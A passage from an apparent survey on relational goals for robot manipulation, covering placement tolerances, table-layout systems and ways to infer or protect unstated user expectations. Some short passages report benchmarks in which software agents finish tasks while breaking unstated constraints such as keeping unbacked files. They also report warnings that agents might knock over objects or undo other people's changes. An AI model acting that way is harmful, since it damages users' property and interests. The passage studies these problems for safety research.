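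The language test favoured predicates because all 102 sentences describe a change in exactly one of the nine predicates. The network only had to learn which value each sentence refers to and which other values are compatible with it. The predicates could not have expressed an instruction such as "move the red block 10 cm to the left", which would have been easy to turn into coordinates.

The coordinate network may also have done poorly because its training penalized the squared distance from the example positions. If the red block can stand to the left or right of the green one, the average of the two positions is inside the green block. A newer generator could perhaps avoid such averages, so the zeros in the table don't establish a limit of coordinates themselves.

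### Goals that leave something open

The clearest advantage of relational goals is flexibility, both in how the block-stacking agent moves and in how it interprets instructions. Neither study suggests that relational goals are easier to learn from than images or coordinates. The studies also didn't change the appearance of the scene after training, so they don't show whether relational agents would cope better with new lighting or a new tablecloth.

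Both studies also used complete goals, so neither tested whether partial goals help an agent learn by giving it fewer conditions to meet. *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares, 2026) tested this with coordinates. Its simulated agents learn from recordings, and the training program turns each situation in a recording into a goal for the movements that led to it. Normally, such a goal includes everything in the situation, down to the angles and speeds of the arm's joints.

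Vélez García and colleagues added a mask $q$, which has a 1 for each variable that matters and a 0 for each one that doesn't. A state $s$ then meets the goal taken from a situation $g$ if the average squared difference over the variables that matter is small enough:

$$\frac{1}{\lVert q\rVert_0}\sum_i q_i\,(s_i-g_i)^2 \le \epsilon_q,$$

where $\lVert q\rVert_0$ is the number of ones in the mask and $\epsilon_q$ sets the tolerance. With a mask that selects only the cube's position, the goal set contains every state with the cube in the right place, wherever the arm is.

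They compared three versions with five learning methods. In one, every goal covered the full state. In another, the mask was fixed before training to fit the official test, which looks mainly at the objects. In the third, the agent practised with many random masks and received the right one only when it was put to use. The averages over the five methods were:

| Task | Full state | Mask chosen at use | Fixed mask |
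|---|---|---|---|
| One cube, "play" recordings | 32% | 84% | 88% |
| One cube, "noisy" recordings | 57% | 94% | 95% |
| Two cubes, "play" recordings | 2% | 33% | 37% |
| Two cubes, "noisy" recordings | 10% | 28% | 39% |
| Mixed scene | 22% | 36% | 43% |
| Mean | 24.5% | 55.0% | 60.6% |

All three versions were tested in the same way, and within each learning method only the goals differed, so this result is better evidence about learning than the other two comparisons. Leaving the arm out of the goal more than doubled the success rate. In simple mazes, where the state contains little besides the agent's position, all three versions scored between 47% and 48%, as expected if the gain came from dropping irrelevant conditions.

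In a maze with a simulated four-legged walker, agents with a fixed mask succeeded in 80% of trials. Agents that had practised with random masks, so that the mask could be chosen later, succeeded in 50%, slightly less than with full-state goals. Some goals also remained difficult however they were specified. One trained agent could switch between goals for the cube's position, its rotation or the gripper's position, but struggled when a goal combined the cube's position and rotation.

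The masked goals are still coordinates, so the gain can't be credited to relations. Such a mask can't express on(cup, saucer), because it can fix both objects' positions or leave both open, but it can't restrict the difference between them. If a designer added that difference to the state as another variable, the agent could practise with goals that are both relational and partial. For an agent that sees only images, Vélez García and colleagues suggest replacing the variables with separate embeddings for each object or with tracked points on the objects, but they haven't yet tested either.

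## Exact placement

A robot told only to put a cup on a plate has to choose the exact spot itself. The range of allowed spots is easy to calculate from the sizes of the plate and cup and the designer's definition of "on".

### How much "cup on plate" leaves open

Suppose the plate is flat and has a radius of 12 cm, the cup's base has a radius of 4 cm, and the whole base must rest on the plate. The cup's centre can then be up to 8 cm from the plate's centre, anywhere in an area of $\pi \times 8^2 \approx 201$ square cm. A goal with a tolerance of 1 cm around a single point allows only about 3.1 square cm, so the relation leaves 64 times as much room. If the handle's direction also matters to within 10 degrees either way, only 20 of the 360 degrees are acceptable, and the factor rises to $64 \times 18 = 1{,}152$. For a plate of radius $R$, a base of radius $r$, a position tolerance $t$ and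 an angle tolerance of $\alpha$ degrees either way, it is

$$\left(\frac{R-r}{t}\right)^2 \times \frac{180}{\alpha}.$$

A looser definition of "on" or a smaller dish changes the result considerably:

| Condition | Area for the cup's centre | Factor, position only | Factor, position and handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base wholly on a 24 cm plate | 201 cm² | 64 | 1,152 |
| Only the cup's centre over a 24 cm plate | 452 cm² | 144 | 2,592 |
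| Base wholly on a flat 14 cm saucer | 28 cm² | 9 | 162 |

Many saucers have a recess that holds the cup, so the relation leaves little open except the direction of the handle. On the flat plate, a robot that picked an allowed position at random would miss the centre by 5.3 cm on average, and would come within 1 cm of it once in 64 attempts. With several objects these odds multiply, so a robot placing four cups on four plates at random would get all four within 1 cm of centre about once in 17 million attempts.

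These factors depend on the chosen tolerance of 1 cm. Batra and colleagues expect sensible tolerances to differ between objects, since a book may go anywhere on a table but a flower has to go into a narrow vase. They suggest that a benchmark could either publish its tolerances or let the agent infer them from background knowledge. If a user would accept the cup anywhere on the plate, the right tolerance is 8 cm, and the relation leaves out nothing the user cares about.

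### When the position matters

The cup's position can matter to a later step. Suppose the user also wants a round bun, 12 cm across, on the same plate. The two fit side by side only if the cup's centre is at least 4 cm from the plate's centre, which rules out a quarter of the allowed positions, including the middle of the plate. A planner that has both on(cup, plate) and on(bun, plate) from the start can leave room for the bun without coordinates from the user. If the requests arrive one at a time, it may put the cup too close to the centre for the bun to fit.

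Batra and colleagues describe two similar cases. Books that may go anywhere on a shelf become harder to place as the shelf fills, and the lowest blocks of a tall tower need precise placement even if the only test is each block's height.

Other tasks require a close fit, such as putting a flower in a narrow vase. Here the relation is already nearly exact, because inside(flower, vase) can be true only if the stem is within a few millimetres of the right place. The relation fully specifies the goal, but it gives the robot little guidance on how to move precisely because it stays false until the stem is in. An exact target pose could help guide the robot without changing what counts as success.

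The third reason is that the user may care how the result looks or which way the handle points. A cup 5 cm off centre holds tea as well as a centred one, so a robot could not infer this preference from physics or from a later step. *Set It Up* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) includes left-handed diners among the people a robot should be able to lay a table for. The right verdict on Hamm's five trials that met the predicates but failed the geometric check also depended on whether the user wanted the object within a region or at an exact spot.

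### A table that two arms can reach

When the user has no such preference, the robot can choose positions that suit its own limits. Xu and colleagues mounted two robot arms on opposite sides of a dining table and had their system generate layouts for the same instructions with and without a limit on reach. For a Western dinner without the limit, the system put the seasonings at the edges of the table, where neither arm could reach them. With a limit of 70 cm, it put them closer to the centre, and the rest of the arrangement still worked.

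For a ramen dinner for two parents and two children, Xu and colleagues tightened the limit from 70 to 60 and then 50 cm. The layout became denser each time, but each child's place stayed grouped with an adult's and the utensils stayed where the diners needed them. With these arms, the robot could not have exactly matched a photograph of the first Western layout. Xu and colleagues present these layouts as examples and don't report success rates for them.

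### More relations, or relations with measurements

One remedy is a larger vocabulary. To tell apart 1,152 combinations of position and angle, it would need at least 11 yes-or-no predicates, because ten can distinguish only 1,024. Set It Up has 48 relations for tables, bookshelves and bedrooms, including "near the front edge", "left of" and several kinds of alignment. It turns a loose instruction, such as "set up a breakfast table for me", into positions as follows:

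1. Somebody writes a structured guide in ordinary language for a whole family of tasks, such as laying dining tables, and supplies five example arrangements.
2. Language models convert the guide into a program, one function at a time, and check each function against the examples.
3. For a new instruction and set of objects, the program produces a list of relations.
4. A separate generator for each relation proposes corrections to the objects' positions and angles. The system adds up the corrections and applies them repeatedly.

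In the last step, each update has the form

$$p' = p - C_t \sum_{R} \epsilon_R(p, g, t) + D_t\,\xi,$$

where $p$ contains the positions and angles, $g$ the objects' shapes, $\epsilon_R$ is the correction for relation $R$, and $\xi$ is random noise. $C_t$ and $D_t$ set the size of the correction and of the noise at stage $t$. For example, a plate can get its place from four relations that put it in the table's central column, near the front edge, and between the fork and the knife.

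The guide and the examples determine the relations, and the rest of the placement is mostly random, because each generator is meant to treat all arrangements that satisfy its relation as equally likely. Adding relations reduces this randomness, but the relations can then be hard to satisfy together. In crowded scenes, hardly any positions satisfied all the relations at once, so objects in the layouts sometimes overlapped slightly or stuck out over an edge.

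Another remedy is to attach a measurement to each relation. *LLM-GROP* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) gets these measurements from a language model. The system prompts the model for an arrangement of the given tableware and rejects contradictory answers, such as one that places an object both below and to the right of another. It then prompts for the distances between objects in centimetres. For a dinner knife and a plate, GPT-3 output 5 to 7 cm. The system draws random positions around these values and discards any that break a relation, make objects overlap or leave an object extending beyond the table.

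This produces several acceptable layouts. For each one, the system estimates the probability $F$ that the robot's plan will succeed and the plan's cost $C$, and it chooses the layout and plan with the highest value of

$$U = \mathcal{R}\,F - C,$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is a fixed bonus for success. The language model therefore sets the approximate distances, and the robot's convenience decides among the samples. Zhang and colleagues report faster execution than two simpler methods, but those methods also chose poor places for the robot to stand, so the comparison doesn't show how much time the choice of layout saved.

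### Poses beneath the symbols

A system can also keep the goal purely relational and leave the coordinates to a lower level. *Hierarchical Planning for Long-Horizon Manipulation with Geometric and Symbolic Scene Graphs* (Zhu, Tremblay and colleagues, 2020) uses two graphs of the same scene. The lower graph stores each object's position and orientation, estimated from camera images. Simple rules convert it into the upper graph, which contains only predicates. The user's goal is also written in predicates, such as On(Can, shelf A).

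A planner works backwards from the goal to find a next step the robot can carry out with a single pick, place or push. A network then uses the lower graph to choose where to put the object, from ten possible values along each of two axes. If the area were 50 cm wide, these values would be about 5 cm apart. The network doesn't choose an orientation.

The network learned from 14,573 successful placements in simulation, so the details it adds reflect what worked physically, not what people preferred. This learning helped even though the goals didn't mention exact positions. In simulated tasks with six objects, the system succeeded in 67% of trials, compared with 18% when it chose the details of its placements and pushes at random. On a real robot, it completed 24 of 34 tasks (70.6%) and 89.6% of the subgoals. These figures count satisfied predicates, so they don't measure how neatly the robot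 placed the objects.

### From a graph to a full scene

*SG-Bot* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2023) generates a complete arrangement from the relations. The robot detects the objects on a table and builds a goal graph from six types of relation: left, right, front, behind, "standing on" and "close by". The relations come either from general rules, such as putting the fork to the left of the plate and the knife to the right, or from a user who edits the graph. A trained generator turns the graph into an imagined scene with a position, size and shape for each object. The robot then matches each real object to its imagined counterpart and moves it there once the space is free.

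In 90 simulated test scenes, the objects' final positions were off by an average of 4.61 cm and their rotations by 0.09 radians, about 5 degrees. StructFormer, which places objects one after another, was off by 11.17 cm and about 10 degrees. Socratic Models, which combines a language model with an object detector and a pick-and-place network, was off by 13.36 cm. The simulation supplied exact object outlines and left out the arm's errors, so most of the 4.61 cm presumably came from the imagined scene and the matching. With an error of that size, a cup meant for the centre would still sit wholly on the 24 cm plate but would hang over the edge of the flat 14 cm saucer.

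Zhai and colleagues also counted a placement as successful if the object's bounding box overlapped the correct one enough. They measured overlap as the volume the two boxes share divided by the total volume they cover. With a threshold of 0.25, SG-Bot succeeded in 53.9% of cases and Socratic Models in 43.7%. With a threshold of 0.50, Socratic Models did slightly better, at 36.6% against SG-Bot's 34.2%. The two thresholds allow a box to shift straight sideways, without turning, by up to 60% and 33% of its width. That is 4.8 and 2.7 cm for a cup 8 cm wide, but only 1.2 and 0.7 cm for a fork 2 cm wide.

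All these scores compare the result with a single reference arrangement, which the researchers built with their own general rules. A fork neatly to the left of the plate but 5 cm from its reference position would count as an error, even though it satisfied the relation. The 4.61 cm therefore measures distance from the dataset's arrangements, and some of that distance may be variation that a user would happily accept.

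### From a graph to a target image

SAGE, the system that Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe, converts relations into target images, so the robot gets a relational plan and a picture for each step. A vision-language model reads the starting scene as a graph, and a language model plans a chain of graphs that differ by one relation at a time. For each new graph, the system edits the current camera image:

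1. A linear regression predicts where the moved objects will be in the image.
2. One network erases them from their old positions.
3. The system looks through recorded demonstrations for an image of the same kind of object in a similar position, and another network inserts that object into the picture.

A policy then moves the robot to match the scene in the edited picture. Li and colleagues recorded 30 demonstrations for each of four tasks, then tested the robot on versions with the steps in a different order. It completed 25 of 30 trials for stacking blocks, 20 for putting fruit in a box, 26 for a barbecue task and 22 for storing blocks in a drawer, or 93 of 120 overall. With pictures from four other image-editing methods, it completed none. Ten people gave SAGE's pictures an average of 9.4 out of 10 for image quality and for how well they matched the intended step.

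Li and colleagues don't report placement errors in centimetres, so their method's accuracy can't be compared directly with SG-Bot's. The method also brings back the problem of excess detail. The regression learns positions from the demonstrations, and the inserted object looks as it did in one of them. If a cup's handle pointed right in the chosen demonstration, it will point right in the target image, and a robot that matched the image closely would turn the cup that way. A linear regression may also average two good positions into a bad one, as the coordinate network of Akakzia and colleagues probably did.

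### How people rated the arrangements

Distance from a reference can't show whether an arrangement suits anyone, so some researchers asked people. For Set It Up, 15 graduate students each rated 45 rendered scenes, with up to three points for function and two for looks. An automatic check also measured how many objects were on the table without colliding. The results for dining tables include several alternatives, some of which used relations and some of which did not:

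| Method | Objects placed without problems | Function (1–3) | Looks (1–2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model gives coordinates, no guide | 63.1% | 1.83 | 1.89 |
| Language model gives coordinates, with guide | 82.1% | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| One generator for whole scenes | 22.7% | 1.13 | 1.20 |
| Language model lists relations in one step | 45.2% | 2.43 | 1.23 |
| Set It Up | 94.0% | 2.86 | 1.87 |

The language model without a guide produced tables that looked as good as Set It Up's but were much less useful. Xu and colleagues explain that the model aligned the coordinates neatly but neglected functions that coordinates don't capture. Relations improved function even when a language model listed them in one step, but contradictory or incomplete lists led to collisions and untidy tables.

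Zhang and colleagues' ratings are less favourable. Ten graduate students scored photographs from a real robot's table-setting trials on a five-point scale. The averages for three tasks, each with three arrangements of obstacles, ranged from 3.06 to 3.93, all below 4, the score meaning that an experienced waiter might make minor adjustments. *Task and Motion Planning with Large Language Models for Object Rearrangement* (2023) first reported that, in simulation, five raters preferred LLM-GROP's layouts to those of three simpler methods, two of which placed objects at random.

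Ratings also depended heavily on the language model. For a mug, a bread plate and a mug mat, layouts from GPT-4 averaged 4.60 and those from Claude 3.5 Sonnet 2.83. For a plate, fork, knife, mug and lid, the older GPT-3 scored 3.79, GPT-4 2.22 and Claude 1.00. A score of 1 means essential items are missing, so the lowest scores may reflect objects that were missing from the table. These models are several generations old, and current ones may differ less.

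In both studies, the raters judged the arrangements by the instruction, by general usefulness and appearance, or by a waiter's standard. They weren't the people who would eat at the table. A layout with the handle on the right could get full marks even if the diner wanted it on the left but hadn't said so.

### Whose detail it is

In most of these systems, the added detail comes from the training data, a language model or the designers. Set It Up gives the user the clearest way to influence that detail, through the guide and the five examples. In one case, the guide placed the seasoning "on the side of the table" and all five examples had it on the right, so the system changed the rule to "on the right side".

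Whoever made the examples may have wanted that, or it may have been a coincidence. If somebody with no preference picks a side at random each time, all five examples will agree on a given detail with a probability of $2 \times (1/2)^5 = 1/16$. But if a table setting has ten such details, the chance that at least one looks like a rule by accident is $1-(15/16)^{10}$, or about 48%. People also have habits they wouldn't insist on, which makes agreement without a real preference even more likely.

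SG-Bot lets users edit relations, but none of the six relation types describes which way a handle points, so the generator sets the direction based on its training scenes. Zhang and colleagues warn that a robot relying on common sense may produce "hallucinations of user preferences", and mention clarifying questions as an alternative. One question about the handle would remove the factor of 18 in the calculation above, but a user would soon tire of answering questions about every object.

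Designers can reduce this problem by treating generated detail only as a suggestion and judging success by the relation. If the cup ends up 3 cm from the suggested spot but still on the plate, the robot can stop. Zhu and colleagues' system works roughly this way. SAGE moves on to the next picture when the policy's predicted actions nearly stop changing, so it doesn't directly check either the relation or the match with the picture.

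### When exact targets secure relations

The opposite approach is to specify positions that the objects can physically reach only if the intended relations hold. In one example from Batra and colleagues, a cup can reach its target height only by standing on the saucer. They extend the example to a spoon whose target is slightly higher, so that it has to go into the cup, and to a key whose centre can reach its target only if the key is turned to fit the lock. The key's target position therefore also determines its orientation. A round saucer does not determine which way a cup faces, so the handle's angle has to be specified separately with either kind of goal.

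Position targets also secure a relation if their tolerances are small enough. Suppose the targets for the cup and the plate have the same centre, and the robot may miss them by up to $t_c$ and $t_p$ respectively. The cup can then be at most $t_c + t_p$ off the plate's centre, so its base is certain to be wholly over the plate if

$$t_c + t_p \le R - r.$$

The limit is 8 cm for the 24 cm plate. Hara and Suzuki used a tolerance of 4 cm for cubes, and if the cup and the plate are each allowed that much error, the total is at most 8 cm, which is just within the limit. The limit for the flat 14 cm saucer is 3 cm, so the cup and saucer could both pass their tests with the cup hanging over the edge.

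The height test has a similar limit. If the plate raises the cup by 1 cm and the height tolerance is also 1 cm, a cup on the bare tabletop passes, and so does a cup on a book about as thick as the plate.

Absolute targets are least suitable when the supporting object may move. Suppose the user slides the plate 30 cm towards a guest after setting a target for the cup. The robot can then reach the target only by bringing the plate back or by finding something else of the same height to put under the cup. With on(cup, plate) as the goal, it could put the cup on the plate wherever the plate is.

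## Relations that users expect but do not state

An unstated relation is one that the user expects to hold at the end but did not include in the goal. Even a small scene has many of them. For example, a cup on a plate satisfies on(cup, plate) even if the plate is on the floor, but the user would object to that result.

### One statement out of ninety

Suppose a cup, a plate, a spoon, a bowl and a napkin lie in a row on a table, in that order from the left. The robot's vocabulary has three relations: "on", "in" and "left of". Each can link any of the six objects to any of the other five, so the number of possible statements is

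$$6 \times 5 \times 3 = 90.$$

Of the 90 possible relations, 15 are true at the start, because five objects are on the table and ten pairs are in left-to-right order. A user who says "cup on plate" specifies one of the 90. With ten objects, the same instruction would specify one of 270.

If "on" requires direct contact and "left of" requires a gap, a robot that puts the cup on the plate without disturbing anything else changes three truth values. On(cup, plate) becomes true, while on(cup, table) and left(cup, plate) become false. The other 87 stay the same. Some of them need no protection, since the table can't end up in the cup. But the napkin could end up in the bowl, and the spoon could fall on the floor, which this vocabulary describes as the spoon being on no other object.

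The user's unstated expectations fall into three classes. Some are relations that already hold and should persist, such as the plate being on the table. Others are conditions that nearly everyone expects of a good result: the cup is upright and in one piece, and the gripper has let go of it. These conditions concern single objects or the robot, so they aren't among the 90. The rest are personal preferences, such as having the handle on the right.

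Imagining a different starting arrangement or a different user usually shows which class an expectation belongs to. If the plate had started on a tray, the user would probably expect it to stay on the tray, but she would want the cup upright in any case. A left-handed user might want the handle on the other side. Some expectations fit two classes. For example, a spoon to the right of the plate may be there by choice or because nobody has moved it.

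People also have expectations about how the robot carries out a task, which no description of the final scene can express. *Tell Me What You Want (What You Really, Really Want)* (Leahy and Siu, 2024) gives the example of fetching an object without waking a baby. Most people who saw the sleeping baby would move quietly without being told.

Leahy and Siu collected such expectations from psychology and the social sciences, and two of them help explain why partial goals cause trouble. One is that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. The other, from law, is that whatever isn't forbidden is allowed. A user who says "cup on plate" follows the first and leaves out what any listener would know, but a planner follows the second and treats whatever she left out as permitted.

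Asking users to be more thorough probably won't solve this. Leahy and Siu point out that experts describe the basic parts of a task less and less as those parts become automatic, so they recommend watching experts work as well as interviewing them. They also suggest a table that pairs common expectations with the parts of the robot, so that designers consider each combination in advance. They don't test either suggestion, and a table made at the design stage would be better suited to ordinary conditions than to one user's preferences.

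### Evidence from software agents

Software agents can easily finish a task while violating what the user left unsaid. *AM-Bench* (2026) compares fully specified tasks with versions in which some information is missing or ambiguous. When the missing or ambiguous information concerned constraints, the task completion rate fell by only 2.1 percentage points, but the share of runs that complied with the constraints fell by 73 points. In the cup scene, a comparable robot would nearly always get the cup onto the plate but often knock the spoon off the table on the way. A success rate that measured only on(cup, plate) would hardly change.

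In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested 16 language models on 205 simulated requests with unstated requirements that the agent could discover by looking around. One request was to delete old documents to free up space, and the unstated requirement was to keep active projects and files that had no backup. The best model met every requirement in 48.3% of the scenarios. That figure is a poor guide to performance on ordinary requests, because they kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed. Neither benchmark involves a robot or a camera.

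### What a photograph adds

A target image of the finished table shows many of these expectations without extra work from the user. The plate is on the table, the cup is upright, and the handle points to the right. But the image also shows a newspaper that somebody happened to leave there, and nothing in it indicates that the handle's direction matters and the newspaper doesn't. The relational goal on(cup, plate) specifies neither the handle's direction nor the newspaper.

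| Fact about the scene | In the target image | In on(cup, plate) | Where else the robot could get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate on table | Yes | No | The starting scene |
| Cup upright | Yes | No | A rule for all users |
| Handle on the right | Yes, unmarked | No | The user or her habits |
| Newspaper on table | Yes, unmarked | No | Not needed |
| Baby not woken | No | No | A rule for all users |

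The best argument for a target image is that it usually leads to less harmful mistakes. A robot that copies an accidental detail wastes effort on lining up a newspaper, whereas one that ignores an expectation may break a bowl. The argument is strongest when the user takes the photograph in the same room shortly before the task. If the picture is from last week, the robot may undo everything people have changed since, for example by moving back a glass that a guest had moved closer to her seat.

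The last column of the table weakens the argument for the target image. A robot with a relational goal also has a camera, so it can already see that the plate is on the table, and its designers can set a single rule for all users that cups must be upright. The photograph provides information the robot can't easily get elsewhere only when it shows personal preferences, which are also the hardest facts to distinguish from accidental details in a single picture.

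This reply works only if the robot uses the starting scene and the general rules, and a plain list of goal predicates doesn't make it do so. Relational goals therefore need something more. The simplest addition is a penalty for disturbing things.

### The "do no harm" test

Batra and colleagues score a robot by the share of target conditions it achieves. They argue that a robot shouldn't get credit for a correct result if it makes a mess of the rest of the scene, so they add a "do no harm" test. A robot that fails the test scores zero, however many target conditions it achieves.

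The task designer chooses the test. Batra and colleagues suggest a simple version that checks that no object outside the task has moved. The test could, for example, compare the space that each object takes up before and after, using the kind of overlap measure that Zhai and colleagues used for SG-Bot. The designer can also set a different threshold for each object, exempt objects that may move, or limit the forces on objects.

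A single overlap threshold for all objects would again let a wide napkin shift much farther than a narrow spoon. The test is also strict in rooms with many objects. If each of 30 objects has a 99% chance of staying in place, and these chances are independent, the robot disturbs at least one object, and so scores zero, in 26% of runs.

The simple version can also miss the expectation that the plate stays on the table, because it covers only objects outside the task and the goal on(cup, plate) makes the plate part of the task. The robot could put the cup on the plate, set both on the floor and still pass. The designer can add a separate condition for the plate, but someone has to notice the problem first.

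The test also penalizes a robot only after it has broken a bowl, so the robot can't use the test to determine beforehand which objects to protect unless the designer makes it part of the goal or the training.

### When everything else should stay the same

The persistence default is a rule, given to the robot in advance, that whatever the goal does not mention should stay as it was. It resembles the frame assumption in planning, that an action changes only the facts its description mentions. But the frame assumption is used to predict what actions do, whereas the persistence default is about what the user wants. A planner with only the frame assumption may choose a short route even though it correctly predicts that the route will knock over a bowl, because the goal doesn't mention the bowl.

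In its strictest form, the default makes "cup on plate" impossible. The goal doesn't mention on(cup, table), so that relation should stay true, but the cup has to leave the table. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, avoid this problem by distinguishing two kinds of constraint. Let $W_0$ be the starting state, $W_j$ the state after action $j$, $W_n$ the final state and $G$ the goal. For a fact $C$, the constraints are:

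$$\text{dont-disturb}(C):\quad \text{if } W_0 \models C, \text{ then } W_j \models C \text{ for every } j,$$

$$\text{restore}(C):\quad \text{if } W_0 \models C, \text{ then } W_n \models C \text{ or } G \models \neg C.$$

The symbol $\models$ means that the fact on the right holds in the state on the left or follows from the goal on the left. A dont-disturb constraint applies throughout the task and overrides the goal, so the robot must refuse an order it can't carry out without violating the constraint. A restore constraint applies only at the end, and the goal overrides it.

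In the cup scene, "the bowl is unbroken" suits dont-disturb, because the robot can't repair a bowl. "The spoon is on the table" suits restore, so the robot may lift the spoon out of the way as long as it puts it back. Restore can also protect the plate, even though the goal mentions it. On(cup, table) is no longer a problem, because the goal requires the cup to be somewhere else.

Weld and Etzioni also explain how a planner can follow these rules. Before it adds an action, it checks whether any effect of that action would violate a dont-disturb constraint. In their example, a program must free disk space but may not delete files that have no backup. If an action would delete one of these files, the program can copy the file to tape first or look for a different action.

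For restore constraints, the planner first finds a way to reach the goal and then adds a cleanup goal for each relation it has disturbed. It skips any cleanup goal it can't achieve. This can leave an avoidable mess, because the planner may have chosen an action with permanent effects when a harmless one was available. Weld and Etzioni say this didn't happen in the cases they investigated, and suggest that most actions in kitchens and on computers are easy to reverse.

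Both constraints protect only what was true when the user gave the command. If the spoon was already on the floor, the robot may leave it there. Otherwise the robot would have to clean up after everyone else, which Weld and Etzioni expect people would find very annoying, especially if it put things away while people were still using them.

### The spoon on the plate

The persistence default is harder to apply when the goal forces other things to change. Suppose the user wants the plate on a shelf, and the spoon is on the plate. The robot can carry the spoon on the plate, which preserves on(spoon, plate) but moves the spoon across the room. It can also take the spoon off first, which keeps the spoon near its old place but ends that relation.

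The rules give different results when the robot must move a plate with a spoon on it. A constraint to restore on(spoon, plate) favours carrying the spoon along with the plate. The simple "do no harm" test rejects this because the spoon isn't part of the task and has moved. The test may also reject laying the spoon on the table directly below its old position, since a thin spoon that drops by the thickness of the plate hardly overlaps the space it occupied before. Every way of moving the plate would then score zero.

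Whether the spoon should stay on the plate depends on why the user wants the plate on the shelf. If the plate is clean and going into storage, the robot should take the spoon off. If a guest will take the plate from the shelf to eat dessert, the spoon should stay on it. The starting scene is the same in both cases, so the robot can't tell which applies by looking more carefully.

Weld and Etzioni recognize a related problem in tasks that use things up, such as breaking eggs for an omelette. Cleanup cannot restore the eggs, but the user clearly accepts losing some. They suggest that an agent should use as little of a valuable resource as possible, but finding the plan that uses the least may require examining every plan that reaches the goal.

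### Counting changes or protecting other people's plans

A planner can also allow unavoidable changes but make as few changes as possible. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, define a side effect as any change not specified in the goal. When a neat robot puts the cup on the plate, it causes two side effects, because on(cup, table) and left(cup, plate) become false. A planner that minimizes side effects would allow these two but avoid any others.

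If the spoon is on the plate, this planner would always move them together, even when putting a clean plate into storage. Counting only "on" relations, moving them together has one side effect, since the plate is no longer on the table. Laying the spoon on the table first would add two more, because the spoon would no longer be on the plate and would now be on the table.

Counting also treats a broken bowl and a shifted napkin as equally bad. A designer could give the bowl more weight, but Klassen and colleagues propose looking at what other people can still do afterwards. They compare the robot to somebody who cooks in a shared kitchen and should leave it usable for the next person, without knowing who that will be or what they will cook. If $H$ is a list of goals that other people might have, and $w_h$ is the importance of goal $h$, the planner minimizes

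$$\sum_{h \in H} w_h \, I(h \text{ is no longer achievable}),$$

where $I$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. They also tested a version that protects particular plans, so that the next person can reach the goal in the way they intended.

Klassen and colleagues tried these methods on small planning problems. In one, a robot truck leaks oil on its way to a factory and blocks the paths of a beaver and a raccoon. The following totals leave out two of the twelve problems, which repeat one of the others with irrelevant objects added.

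| Planner | Unrequested changes | Blocked plans | Blocked goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77 | 40 | 6 |
| Fewest changes | 50 | 33 | 4 |
| Protects plans | – | 11 | – |
| Protects goals | – | – | 1 |

Planning to minimize changes removed about a third of the changes but only 7 of the 40 blocked plans. In one problem, it blocked a goal that the ordinary planner had left achievable. At least in these problems, the number of changes is a poor measure of how much a robot gets in people's way. Planning that protected goals was slower, however, taking between 14 and 97 seconds per problem, compared with about half a second for ordinary planning.

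Protecting other people's goals would stop the robot from putting the spoon on top of a tall cupboard, where a child couldn't reach it. It wouldn't make the robot turn the cup's handle to the right, because the user can drink from the cup either way. The designer also has to supply the list $H$, so it too could omit expectations that nobody thought of.

All these methods depend on the vocabulary. Klassen and colleagues note that a planner can't avoid breaking a vase if it has no way to represent that the vase is broken. Designers usually write a vocabulary for one kind of task, so the planner can't represent many side effects. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022) argues that incomplete goals may also become an important problem for future symbolic planners. Learned vocabularies could cover more side effects, but selection methods like those of ExoPredicator and UniPred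 drop any predicate that doesn't help the planner with its training tasks, possibly including the one for whether the bowl is broken.

An agent that plans with embeddings could try to do without a vocabulary by penalizing the latent distance between the starting scene and the predicted one. But this would also penalize moving the cup, which is the point of the task, and would probably penalize moving a large napkin more than moving a small spoon.

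Other people acting in the same room create another difficulty. Klassen and colleagues quote a warning from Amodei and colleagues that an agent penalized for any distance from the starting state would also resist changes it didn't cause. If a guest picked up the spoon while the robot was working, the robot might try to put it back. Klassen and colleagues, like Weld and Etzioni, avoid this by assuming that nobody else acts until the robot has finished, but this is seldom true at a dinner table.

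### Clues in how the scene was left

People have usually arranged a room before a robot starts work in it, so the starting scene contains clues about what they want. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) cites 2019 work by Shah and colleagues on inferring implicit preferences. The general idea is that an arrangement is better evidence of a preference if it would be unlikely without one. Bowls nested in order of size are better evidence than a newspaper lying at an angle, because the bowls probably took more effort to arrange.

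Suppose the robot has to add a cup to a table where four cups already stand with their handles pointing right. Before looking at them, it gives a 10% probability to the user wanting handles on the right. If she does, all four will point right. If she doesn't care, assume that each handle is equally likely to point in any of four directions, so all four point right with a probability of $(1/4)^4 = 1/256$. By Bayes' rule, the odds that she has the preference are

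$$\frac{0.1}{0.9} \times \frac{1}{1/256} \approx 28,$$

or a probability of about 97%. With only one cup on the table, the same calculation gives 31%.

But the result depends on how people behave when they don't care. A right-handed person may put down 80% of cups with the handle on the right from habit. Without any preference, that person would still place four cups in a row this way 41% of the time, so seeing four would raise the robot's estimate that the user has a preference only from 10% to 21%. To use the clue well, the robot needs to know the user's habits, which it can't learn from one look at the table.

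Seeing the same table on several days would help the robot more. If the newspaper is in a different place each time and the handles always point right, the newspaper's position is probably accidental. The robot still couldn't tell a habit from a preference, but following a harmless habit has little downside.

The starting scene is also a poor guide to what the user wants to change. A cup that has stood on the bare table all week may look as if it belongs there, but the user may have asked for help because it was left there.

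### Asking only when expectations conflict

A robot can ask about expectations it can't infer, but asking about each of the 89 unstated relations would be unreasonable. Tulli and colleagues look for the fewest questions that still let the robot satisfy the user. They deal with implicit subgoals, states that the user expects the robot to pass through on the way to the goal.

Users may not state some of the relations they expect because they think those relations are unavoidable. A tourist who asks for a route to a museum may expect to walk through the city centre and across the river, but not ask for this because she thinks every route involves it. A guide who knows about the metro could then take her there underground. Similarly, a user who thinks a cup can't fit on a plate until somebody removes the spoon may not mention the spoon. A robot that finds enough room for the cup beside the spoon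 would leave the spoon where it is.

Tulli and colleagues' method works as follows:

1. The robot starts with a set of possible ways in which the user may picture the task.
2. In each of them, it finds the bottlenecks, which are the states that every route to the goal passes through. These are the candidates for implicit subgoals.
3. It works out which candidates it can satisfy together.
4. If it can satisfy all of them, it does so without asking. Otherwise, it asks whether particular candidates matter, beginning with those it can't reach at all.

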